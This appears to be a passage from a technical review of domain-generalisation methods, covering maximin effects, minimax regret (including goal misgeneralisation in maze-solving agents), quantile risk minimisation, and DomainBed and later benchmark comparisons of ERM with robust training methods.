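The zero baseline comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*. They consider linear regression in which the coefficients $b$ vary between domains but the inputs keep the same matrix of second moments, $\Sigma$. The label has mean zero. A rule with coefficients $\beta$ has explained variance

$$V(\beta, b) = \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}[(Y - X\beta)^2] = 2\beta^\top\Sigma b - \beta^\top\Sigma\beta,$$

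which measures how much better it does than always predicting zero. The maximin effects are the coefficients with the largest explained variance in the worst domain.

The maximin effects are the point nearest zero in the convex hull of the domains' coefficients, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The squared distance of a point $\gamma$ from zero is measured here by $\gamma^\top\Sigma\gamma$. This follows from a game in which we choose $\beta$ to maximise the explained variance $V$ and an opponent chooses $b$ to minimise it. Because $V$ is linear in $b$, letting the opponent choose averages makes no difference. If the opponent plays $\gamma$, the best reply is $\beta = \gamma$, which explains a variance of $\gamma^\top\Sigma\gamma$. The opponent therefore plays the point in the hull where this is smallest.

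In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's example, two independent inputs each have variance 1. Their coefficients are $(1, \eta)$, where $\eta$ varies evenly between −4 and 6. Pooled regression gives $(1, 1)$ because $\eta$ averages 1. Its explained variance is $2\eta$, which averages 2 but ranges from −8 to 12, and a negative value means that always predicting zero would do better. The maximin effects are $(1, 0)$, and their explained variance is 1 for every $\eta$. This is half the average for pooled regression, but it is always better than predicting zero.

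Minimising the largest regret also gives $(1, 1)$ here, since 1 is midway between −4 and 6. This rule is sensitive to extreme domains. If $\eta$ could reach 20, it would give $(1, 8)$, while the maximin effects would stay at $(1, 0)$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that adding a domain either leaves the maximin effects unchanged or moves them closer to zero.

The same property can make the method very cautious. If the only input has a coefficient of 1 in nineteen domains and −0.1 in a twentieth, the hull contains zero and the method predicts zero everywhere. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat such a result as a warning that ordinary regression may mislead. The method's predictions also depend on the baseline used to measure improvement. If the baseline were pooled regression, whose coefficients lie inside the hull, no rule could improve on it in every domain, and the method would return pooled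 regression.

They illustrate the method on ten years of minute-by-minute prices, predicting the euro–dollar exchange rate from the last five minutes of returns on twelve financial instruments. Pooled regression had more than half a million training observations for 60 coefficients, but it did well mainly in the early part of the training period and much worse on later data. The maximin rule, fitted to three consecutive blocks of the training period, performed more evenly and predicted the later data better. This is one series, divided rather arbitrarily into blocks, but it shows that pooled regression can predict poorly when the relation changes over time, even with a large sample.

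Magging, short for maximin aggregating, is a quicker way to compute the same thing (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016, *Magging*). It fits a separate regression in each domain, then averages them using weights that minimise the mean square of the combined predictions. Opposing effects cancel, but an effect that every domain shares remains. For instance, with coefficients $(1, -4)$ and $(1, 6)$, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give $(1, 0)$. Any regression method works for the first step, and separate computers can fit the domains in parallel. However, Freni and colleagues prove that when the distribution of inputs also differs between domains, the best worst-case predictor need not be an average of the domains' own predictors. In their simulations of that case, magging no longer consistently beat a pooled method.

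### What minimax regret guarantees

Agarwal and Zhang turned Savage's regret into a method for training on a sample. Their example of the noise problem has two distributions, one that always produces 0.1 and one that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must estimate the mean and may answer only 0.3 or 0.6. Answering 0.3 gives a risk of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, while answering 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. The minimax rule picks 0.6 and the regret rule picks 0.3. Compared with 0.3, answering 0.6 lowers the risk by 0.03 on the noisy distribution and raises it by 0.21 on the other.

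Their theory assumes that every target distribution reweights the training distribution in one of a finite number of known ways, and that no example's weight exceeds $B$. With $n$ training examples and a bounded loss that changes smoothly enough, the trained predictor $\hat f$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$\max_e \text{Regret}_e(\hat f) \;\le\; \min_f \max_e \text{Regret}_e(f) \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

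The last term leaves out factors for the size of the model class and the number of distributions. If some predictor is nearly the best in every domain, the method finds one that is nearly as good. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean that is the same in every domain, while the variance differs. The minimax regret bound then limits the risk in each domain to roughly that domain's own variance, while the minimax risk bound limits it only to the largest variance in any domain.

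Under squared error with a convex class of predictors, the sampling error in the regret bound shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Agarwal and Zhang prove that worst-case risk can't match this rate under the same assumptions. Regret is the difference between two predictors' losses on the same examples, so much of the noise cancels, which doesn't happen when estimating raw risk.

They also propose a rescaled version, which divides each domain's regret by a number $c_e$ that grows with the size of the domain's weights. Domains that differ greatly from the training distribution are harder to estimate, and in the basic method they loosen the bound for all the others. Suppose the largest weight is 2 in one domain and 50 in another, and one predictor is best in both. Under squared error, the basic bound is proportional to $50/n$ in both domains, while the rescaled bound is proportional to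 $2/n$ in the first and $50/n$ in the second. If no predictor is best in both, the rescaled method may allow up to 25 times as much regret in the second domain as in the first, which is a drawback for anyone most concerned about unusual domains.

Regret depends on the best available predictor in each domain, so minimising worst-case regret can lead to odd choices. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three predictors, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

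| Predictor | Risk, domain 1 | Risk, domain 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | **0.5** |
| $f_3$ | $0.5+\epsilon$ | 0.4 | $0.5+\epsilon$ |

The regret rule chooses $f_2$, whose risk is barely lower than that of $f_3$ in domain 1 and 0.5 higher in domain 2. The minimax risk rule sensibly chooses $f_3$. The regret rule chooses differently because of $f_1$, which neither rule would pick. If we remove $f_1$, the lowest risk in domain 1 rises to 0.5 and the regret rule switches to $f_3$. This is Chernoff's objection to Savage again, and it matters in machine learning practice because a flexible model that overfits a small domain can make the lowest achievable risk there look far too low, which inflates the regret of every other model.

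Unequal difficulty between domains can matter even without noise. In the example of Fries and colleagues where one direction must summarise two domains, the worst-case choice keeps 36% of the variance in each. The regret choice keeps 54% in the first and 24% in the second, because the best direction for each domain alone could keep 90% in the first and 60% in the second. Someone who cares about the absolute quality of the summary in the harder domain would not want the regret choice.

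To compute the solution, Agarwal and Zhang first train a predictor on each domain alone to estimate its lowest risk. They then alternate between training on a weighted mixture of the domains and raising the weights of those with high regret, much as GroupDRO raises the weights of those with high loss. Their analysis requires about $n^2$ rounds, each with a full training run, so the method is poorly suited to large networks.

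Freni and colleagues have a method that needs less computation, for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They grow the trees as usual and then adjust the values that the trees predict to minimise the largest risk or regret. On house prices in California, they trained on 20 counties and measured the largest error over five others. With plain squared error as the risk, the adjusted forest beat an ordinary one in four of the five splits, for instance with a largest error of 0.586 against 0.765. In the remaining split it did worse, at 0.653 against 0.525. The held-out counties in that split were relatively easy to predict, and Freni and colleagues suggest that such counties don't determine the maximum. Because this comparison used squared error, it doesn't show whether minimising regret would have avoided the worse result.

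### An agent that learns the wrong goal

The best recent case for minimax regret comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse searching mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. An agent that has learnt to go to the corner (a proxy goal) does almost as well in training as one that has learnt to find the cheese. If the cheese moves, the first agent still runs competently to the corner. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it is the reinforcement-learning version of the cow-on-the-beach example.

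Each maze layout, or level, corresponds to a domain. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return under the true goal that is more than $C$ below the best possible. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training ends within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum, which allows for imperfect training.

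The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy that training might produce pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. This is because ignoring the cheese reduces return by at most 1, and only in a share $\alpha$ of the levels, so the average falls by at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem does not show that this failure is likely.

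The second theorem shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution of levels. The theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them and the smallest worst-case regret is zero. This assumption does not hold in the noisy regression example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the result to agents that see only part of the level, but the guarantee is then weaker by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid.

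Worst-case return would not work as well as regret. If one maze has no path to the cheese, every policy earns nothing there, so all policies have the same worst case. A domain full of noise has the same effect. Regret in the unsolvable maze is zero, so the adversary chooses a different one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in the second it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, but the test levels have ten keys and three chests, so an agent that overvalues keys wastes time collecting them. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

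Ordinary training on randomly sampled levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels to generalise correctly in the first and third worlds, and about 1% in the second. The regret-based methods store levels where estimated regret is high and train on those. In the first world, they all generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels. The most advanced method, which also makes small random edits to stored levels, did so at every positive share in all three worlds when it was given the best possible return for each level.

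That knowledge came from an algorithm that solves each maze exactly, which few real tasks allow. Without it, the methods estimated regret by comparing the agent's current return with the best it had ever achieved in that level. This estimate failed badly in the world of keys and chests. The agent rarely happened to get a high return where chests were scarce, so the levels it most needed seemed to have little regret, and the method with edits did worse than ordinary training.

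The uncertainty set in this work is also limited to the levels that the generator can produce, so someone has to build a generator that moves the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that editing levels could prevent the failure even when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, but only if the edits could create them. The methods also assume that the reward is correct in these rare levels, where designers are perhaps least likely to have checked it.

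### Average risk over a distribution of domains

All of these methods still prepare for the worst domain. An older formulation treats domains as random, like patients arriving at a clinic. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, extending a conference paper of 2011, assume that the training domains and the new domain are independent draws from one distribution $\mu$. They minimise

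$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mu}\,[R_e(f)],$$

the average risk in a new domain. Unlike ERM, their training objective gives each domain equal weight.

Their main application is the blood-test problem that Muandet and colleagues also studied. Most cell types show the same broad tendencies in all patients, so a common distribution is plausible. The predictor takes as input both the cell and the new patient's whole unlabelled sample, so it can adjust to the patient without refitting. Strict domain generalisation, however, rules out using that sample.

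The conflict between doing well on average and doing well in the worst domain nearly disappears when the distribution of a patient's measurements determines how they relate to the labels. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the predictor with the lowest average risk is then also the best possible one in almost every domain, so its regret in those domains is zero.

### A chosen quantile of the risks

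Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, look for something between the average and the maximum. They also assume a distribution over domains, and minimise the level $t$ that the risk stays below with a chosen probability $\alpha$:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim\mu}\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ this is the median risk, and with $\alpha=1$ it is the worst case, except that it ignores domains of probability zero.

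Suppose that predictor A has a risk of 0.1 in 95% of domains and 0.9 in the rest, while predictor B has a risk of 0.3 everywhere. B has the lower worst-case risk, but A has the lower average risk, 0.14, and the lower $\alpha$-quantile of risk for every $\alpha$ up to 0.95. Above 0.95, B is better. The user has to decide what share of domains may fail, a choice that a hospital manager can understand. But the criterion does not depend on how badly those domains fail, so A's score at $\alpha = 0.95$ would be the same if its risk in them were 1.

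High quantiles are hard to estimate. Ten random domains have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%. Eastwood and colleagues place a smooth curve over each observed risk, so that the estimated distribution extends beyond the largest one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, their method pushes the training risks towards equality, as risk extrapolation does, and under further conditions recovers the causal predictor. The result then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Eastwood and colleagues report better results than competing methods on several standard datasets, and acknowledge that estimating a quantile precisely requires many domains.

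Minimising the maximum error over training domains can still give a guarantee of this kind. Dwork and colleagues choose a predictor with low error on every sampled domain, and prove that with enough sampled domains it also has low error on most new ones.

### Many rounds instead of one

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) attack the worst case most directly, in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*. They object that researchers use the minimax rule to guarantee good performance, without expecting anyone to choose the next domain maliciously. A learner that prepares for the worst mixture but keeps meeting the same domain should start to expect that domain, and a single-round rule gives it no way to do so.

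In their game the learner picks parameters $\hat\beta_t$ in each round $t$, an adversary picks a mixture of the domains, and the learner suffers the resulting risk $f_t(\hat\beta_t)$. The aim is a low cumulative regret,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\hat\beta_t) - \min_\beta \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(\beta).$$

Regret here is measured against the best single predictor for the whole sequence, not the best predictor in each domain. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with at least a minimum curvature), the adversary can generally force regret to grow like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. ERM, which minimises the total risk over all rounds so far, achieves this rate, so no method can improve on its rate in this game, and its average regret per round goes to zero. The guarantee gets much weaker, and the computation much harder, when the adversary may also extrapolate with negative weights.

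Suppose that in the opening example the learner has seen each domain once, so that ERM predicts 0.4. If the next ten rounds all come from the quiet domain, ERM's prediction falls to 0.07 and its risk to 0.104. The minimax rule still predicts 0.8, and its risk is 0.74 in each of those rounds. But if the noisy domain then returns, ERM's risk in that round is 1.44, while the minimax rule's is 0.90.

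This approach works without a distribution over domains, provided that feedback arrives after every round, the model may be updated, and early mistakes are tolerable. Its convexity assumption excludes neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues offer it as a supplement, and accept that the single-round view suits safety-critical uses in which even a small mistake could be fatal.

People who need a guarantee for every domain can also reply that good results elsewhere do nothing for the patients of a hospital where the model fails, and that a manufacturer who ships a device once may never hear about its errors. The average and the quantile also depend on how common each kind of domain will be. If a predictor fails in 5% of domains under $\mu$, and those domains turn out to be five times as common in use, it fails in 25%. A bound on the largest risk or regret doesn't change with these proportions.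 Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly conclude that, in their mazes, only a minimax-regret policy can be robust to every distribution of levels.

The value of that robustness depends on whether one predictor can do well in every domain. One policy can do well in all the mazes because the agent sees the layout. In the opening example, $\theta$ must be the same in both domains, and the larger of the two regrets is at least 0.16 for any choice of $\theta$.

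## The case for ordinary pooled training

GroupDRO, IRM and risk extrapolation each come with an argument that the method should beat ERM in a new domain. Until 2020 it was hard to tell whether they did on real images, because researchers tested each method with their own choice of datasets, networks and settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then built DomainBed, a common test bed, and found that ERM did about as well as any of the other methods.

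### Nine methods under the same conditions

The first release of DomainBed, in 2020, compared ERM with eight other methods on seven datasets. Two of the datasets contain handwritten digits. One is Colored MNIST, and the other has domains that differ in the angle of the digits. The remaining five contain pictures, grouped into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or by the location of the camera trap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and averaged the accuracy over the held-out domains. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of a penalty. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

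The experimenter still has to pick one of the 20 combinations without seeing the test domain. Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of each training domain, pools these held-out portions, and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them. Leave-one-domain-out validation omits each training domain in turn and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried an "oracle", which picks the network that does best on data from the test domain. They don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, since it needs data that a real user wouldn't have.

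For the version published in 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz added five methods, including V-REx, and trained 58,000 networks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for both versions.

| Version and way of choosing settings | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| 2020, leave one domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
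| 2020, oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 (MMD) |
| 2021, training-domain validation | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 67.5 (CORAL) |
| 2021, leave one domain out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 65.0 (CORAL) |
| 2021, oracle | 68.7 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 69.2 (CORAL) |

CORAL and MMD train the network to produce features with similar distributions in every domain. With training-domain validation, V-REx averaged 65.6% in the published version, below ERM's average.

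Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method beat ERM by more than one point, however they chose the settings. That is true of the 2020 results, but in the 2021 results CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points when they chose the settings by leaving one domain out. They add that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, and they advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

ERM's average lead over IRM and GroupDRO is also uneven across datasets. In the 2020 results with training-domain validation, most of it comes from DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in six styles, where ERM scored 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and GroupDRO 33.7%. On the other six datasets, the three methods averaged 71.3%, 71.1% and 70.9% respectively. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that IRM and GroupDRO seldom help on such data, but weaker evidence that ERM is better.

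### What a better network adds

Changing the network made more difference than changing the method. In the 2021 version, replacing the image network ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points. That average includes the two digit datasets, where the network stayed the same, so the gain on the five picture datasets was about 5 points. On the same five, CORAL beat ERM by 1.3 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that for networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy in new domains depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet.

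A bound from Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, helps to explain when low training risk should carry over. Let $\pi(c)$ be the share of class $c$ in a domain, $R_{\text{old},c}$ the training risk on that class, and $P_c$ the distribution of the network's features within it. Then

$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}} + \sum_c |\pi_{\text{new}}(c)-\pi_{\text{old}}(c)|\,R_{\text{old},c} + L\sum_c \pi_{\text{new}}(c)\,W_1(P_{\text{new},c},P_{\text{old},c}),$$

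where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the features and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of cows and 10% of camels, and the training data contain equal numbers of each, so the overall error is 6%. In the new domain, 80% of the animals are camels. If cows and camels each produce the same features as before, the third term is zero and the bound is 9.6%, compared with an actual error of 8.4%. ERM lowers the first two terms directly, and a good pretrained network may keep the third small.

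Yeom and colleagues conclude that ERM is insufficient, because a network that lowers its training risk by learning a shortcut may increase the third term. This can happen, as with the cow on the beach, but an upper bound can't show that it does. Theory of this kind also leaves much of ERM's success unexplained. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested an older, influential bound from domain adaptation and found that it did not closely account for how well ERM does in new domains.

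### Why the validation set decides the result

On Colored MNIST, the way of choosing settings matters more than the method. In the 2020 release, IRM scored 51.8% with training-domain validation and 70.2% with the oracle, while ERM scored 52.0% and 58.5%.

DomainBed holds out each of the three colour domains in turn. When the test domain is the one where colour is reversed, a rule based on colour gets 85% of the validation images right, while a network that reads every digit correctly gets 75%. Training-domain validation therefore ranks the colour rule above a successful IRM run, even though the colour rule scores 10% on the test domain. IRM with a weak penalty behaves much like ERM, so the 20 hyperparameter combinations will usually include something close to ERM, and validation will select it.

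When the reversed domain is among the training domains, colour predicts the label poorly even in the pooled data, so ERM should learn to use the digits' shapes and score close to 75%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to ERM's reported 52.0%, so ERM probably does well in two domains and gets nearly everything wrong in the third.

With the reversed domain held out, picking the network with the best accuracy on its worst training domain would still favour the colour rule, whose worst training accuracy is 80%, over a rule with 75% accuracy. Choosing a validation set also means assuming which domains will come next. If the set contains only mixtures of the training domains, selecting on it can undo the benefit of a training method designed for a larger set of domains.

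Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a way to choose its settings is incomplete. This seems right for anyone who has to deploy a model. IRM's 70.2% result depends on labelled data from the test domain, and a user with such data could train on it. Even with the oracle, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM on the other six datasets in the 2020 release.

But one can choose settings for a reversed correlation without test data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, first train a network to guess which domain an image came from, given the image and its label. On Colored MNIST, the useful clue to the domain is whether the colour matches the label. They then pair each image with one that has similar domain-revealing features but a different label, such as a cow on grass with a camel on grass. They use these pairs for both training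 and validation, and otherwise train with ERM.

Their average accuracy on Colored MNIST was 71.2%, with 69.7% in the domain where colour is reversed. That is about as good as IRM with the oracle. The result depends on the assumption that the features distinguishing the domains are the unreliable ones.

### Balancing groups without an adversary

When the groups are known, much simpler changes to ERM come close to GroupDRO. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared GroupDRO with reweighting, which samples small groups more often, and with subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each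 combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting by class only | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
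| GroupDRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

GroupDRO's lead of 1.7 points over subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that dataset, subsampling averages 82.2% and GroupDRO 81.3%. Subsampling was also about seven times faster per pass through the data. On Waterbirds, it kept only 224 of the 4,795 pictures, 56 from each of the four groups, and still did slightly better than GroupDRO trained on the full set. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either these tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the extra data.

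The ERM row is perhaps more surprising. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 63.7% for ERM on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, so a wider search over settings seems to have closed much of the original gap.

MultiNLI is different because only about 7% of its sentence pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so the shortcut helps with a small part of the data and a model has to learn much more. Subsampling discards more than 95% of the training pairs to remove a fairly mild correlation. Idrissi and colleagues think GroupDRO's changing weights can discourage the shortcut more gently. They conclude that simple balancing may be enough only where the spurious correlation dominates the data.

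Balancing still assumes that all groups will be equally common in the future population, and it needs group labels. Even ERM's scores in the table depend on group labels, because Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for GroupDRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Group labels were therefore more useful for choosing the model than for training it.

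### Retraining only the last layer

Pooled training may fail on rare groups even when the network has learnt the right features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

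The problem is therefore largely in the last layer, which gives the background features too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the rest of the network fixed and refit that layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. This takes minutes on one GPU. On Waterbirds, methods of this kind and GroupDRO both score about 92%.

A harder test used images made of two pictures, one above the other. The top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom picture was the object to classify. When the two always agreed in training, the network used only the top picture and scored 0% on mismatched pairs. A new last layer could still classify the bottom picture with high accuracy if it showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks. When the two agreed in 99% of training images, a new last layer succeeded in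 all three cases. Ordinary training evidently keeps more useful information than its worst-group accuracy suggests, but not always enough for a new last layer to classify the object.

Retraining needs a balanced set of examples, so someone must already know which correlation to break. In medicine that is often unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues mention pneumonia detectors that relied on hospital-specific metal markers in the X-rays, which were unrelated to the disease. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

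### Benchmarks in which the shortcut still works

Supporters of worst-case methods can reply that DomainBed hardly tests what those methods are designed to do. It reports averages, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain probably changes how the pictures look but not how they relate to the labels. Arjovsky and colleagues had already conceded that ERM has a good chance of working well in such cases.

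Researchers who measure performance on the worst held-out domain have sometimes found that worst-case methods do better than pooled training, including on tabular data such as Californian house prices and ecosystem measurements.

The strongest criticism of the benchmarks concerns accuracy on the line, a pattern across many models in which higher accuracy on the training domains goes with higher accuracy on the test domains. If shortcuts were doing serious harm, one would expect the opposite. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern is an artefact because the popular benchmarks contain no shift in the spurious correlations large enough to hurt a model that uses them. They argue that this is also why ERM so often performs best.

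A test on Colored MNIST can fail to expose a model's reliance on colour even if the correlation between colour and label shifts. If colour agreed with the label in 80% of test images, down from 85% in training, a model that used only colour would score 80%, while one that read every digit perfectly would score 75%. The colour model would do better in the test, as it did in training. The digit model does better only when agreement falls below 75%, so a benchmark needs a fairly large shift before ignoring colour improves a model's score.

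The choice of training domains also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes two versions of Colored MNIST, each with an extra domain. Adding a domain where the link between colour and label was weaker but ran in the usual direction left accuracy in the reversed domain far below the median. Adding a domain where the link was reversed brought the worst and median accuracies close together.

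Averaging over the test examples can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search the test data of widely used benchmarks and find subsets that make sense as categories and in which the accuracy-on-the-line pattern breaks down. Anyone who looks through enough test examples can collect some that the most accurate models get wrong, just as an adversary free to choose the weights can. The evidence therefore depends on the subsets being coherent, because a hospital's whole caseload could plausibly consist of a coherent subset but not of a random collection of hard pictures.

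In partial answer, defenders of ERM can fairly say that harmful reversals may be rare, since datasets collected from real sources rarely contain them. Removing the datasets where ERM does well gives a better test of robustness, but it can't show how often anyone needs that robustness. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* reports that Salaudeen's own concern is with critical uses, where he thinks too many researchers assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy.

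### Searching for the hardest domain

A benchmark tests methods only on the domains that somebody collected, and results from a few domains can be misleading. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) show this in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*. They made many new test domains by corrupting existing pictures and measured each one's distance from the training data in the network's feature space. Across domains at the same distance, one method's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90%, and the ranking of methods changed from domain to domain.

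They propose computing the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball in feature space instead. If $Q$ is the training distribution, $z_0$ an example's features and $\rho$ the radius, the maximum over all distributions in the ball equals

$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^2 + \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\max_z\big(\ell(z,y) - \gamma\,\|z-z_0\|^2\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Each example moves to the features $z$ that maximise its loss minus a distance penalty weighted by $\gamma$, and the outer minimisation chooses $\gamma$. To compare networks, Mehra and colleagues define one unit as the distance to a distribution in which every example has moved just far enough for the network to misclassify it.

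By construction, a ball of radius 1 contains a distribution on which the network gets everything wrong. The domains on which it had 75% to 90% accuracy were at a distance of 1.2, outside that ball. The certificate is correct but very pessimistic about the corruptions and styles tested, which illustrates why a defender of ERM might distrust worst-case evaluation.

A causal diagram can restrict the search to more plausible domains. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, ask the user to state which variables influence which, and which mechanisms may differ in the new domain. Their algorithm then looks for the causal model with the highest risk among those that fit the diagram and reproduce the training data. If the diagram is right and the data are plentiful, the result is the exact worst case.

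In one of their examples, the label depends on ten causes and hidden noise. An unstable signal reveals the noise almost perfectly in training, and a separate effect of the label behaves the same way in all domains. The table gives the error of three classifiers.

| Inputs the classifier uses | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | One new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and the unstable signal | 1% | 4% | 49% |
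| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The stable effect | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier has the lowest training error, but the search finds a domain where its error is 90%. The third is minimax, with a worst-case error of about 5%. Using only the causes is needlessly cautious here, because the diagram rules out any change in how the effect arises.

When the link between colour and label in Colored MNIST could change freely, the worst-case error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for GroupDRO and 65% for IRM. Random guessing gives 50% error, and a network that sees only grey images reaches 25%. DomainBed's averages had put all three methods at about 48% error with training-domain validation, so they did not show how badly GroupDRO can fail.

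This is strong evidence that a method can do well on average and still fail badly in the worst case, but it comes from a single artificial dataset. GroupDRO was also not designed for domains outside the mixtures of its training domains. Jalaldoust and colleagues' algorithm, which repeatedly adds the hardest domain to the training data, reaches the optimal 25%. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal because only their algorithm receives the diagram.

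### Newer benchmarks and pretrained models

Recent comparisons repeat much of DomainBed's result. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, though not IRM or GroupDRO, and chose all settings by training-domain validation. The best specialised method scored 66.6% at classifying a speaker's sentiment as positive or negative, and ERM scored 65.6%.

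They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which understates some of their own results. On recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, the best method reached 64.9% against ERM's 59.8%. On diagnosing faults in motors from vibration and noise, the best reached 78.2% against 69.9%. But nobody could have known in advance which method to use, since the one that did best on the kitchen task came last on motors, below ERM.

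The motor task used a small four-layer network, whereas the video and text tasks started from pretrained ones. This fits the view that ERM needs good features to compete, though one dataset is weak evidence. The motor task's average also hides a weak domain, an operating condition under which ERM diagnosed only 42% of cases correctly, compared with 99.8% for a network trained on data from that condition.

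Pretraining also complicates the comparison. When a benchmark holds out photographs, they are not really new to a network pretrained on millions of labelled photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) therefore proposes pretraining without labels, or not pretraining at all, and testing on several domains at once. This would isolate each method's contribution more clearly. The problem matters less in practice, since a hospital that can download a good pretrained network has no reason to do without it.

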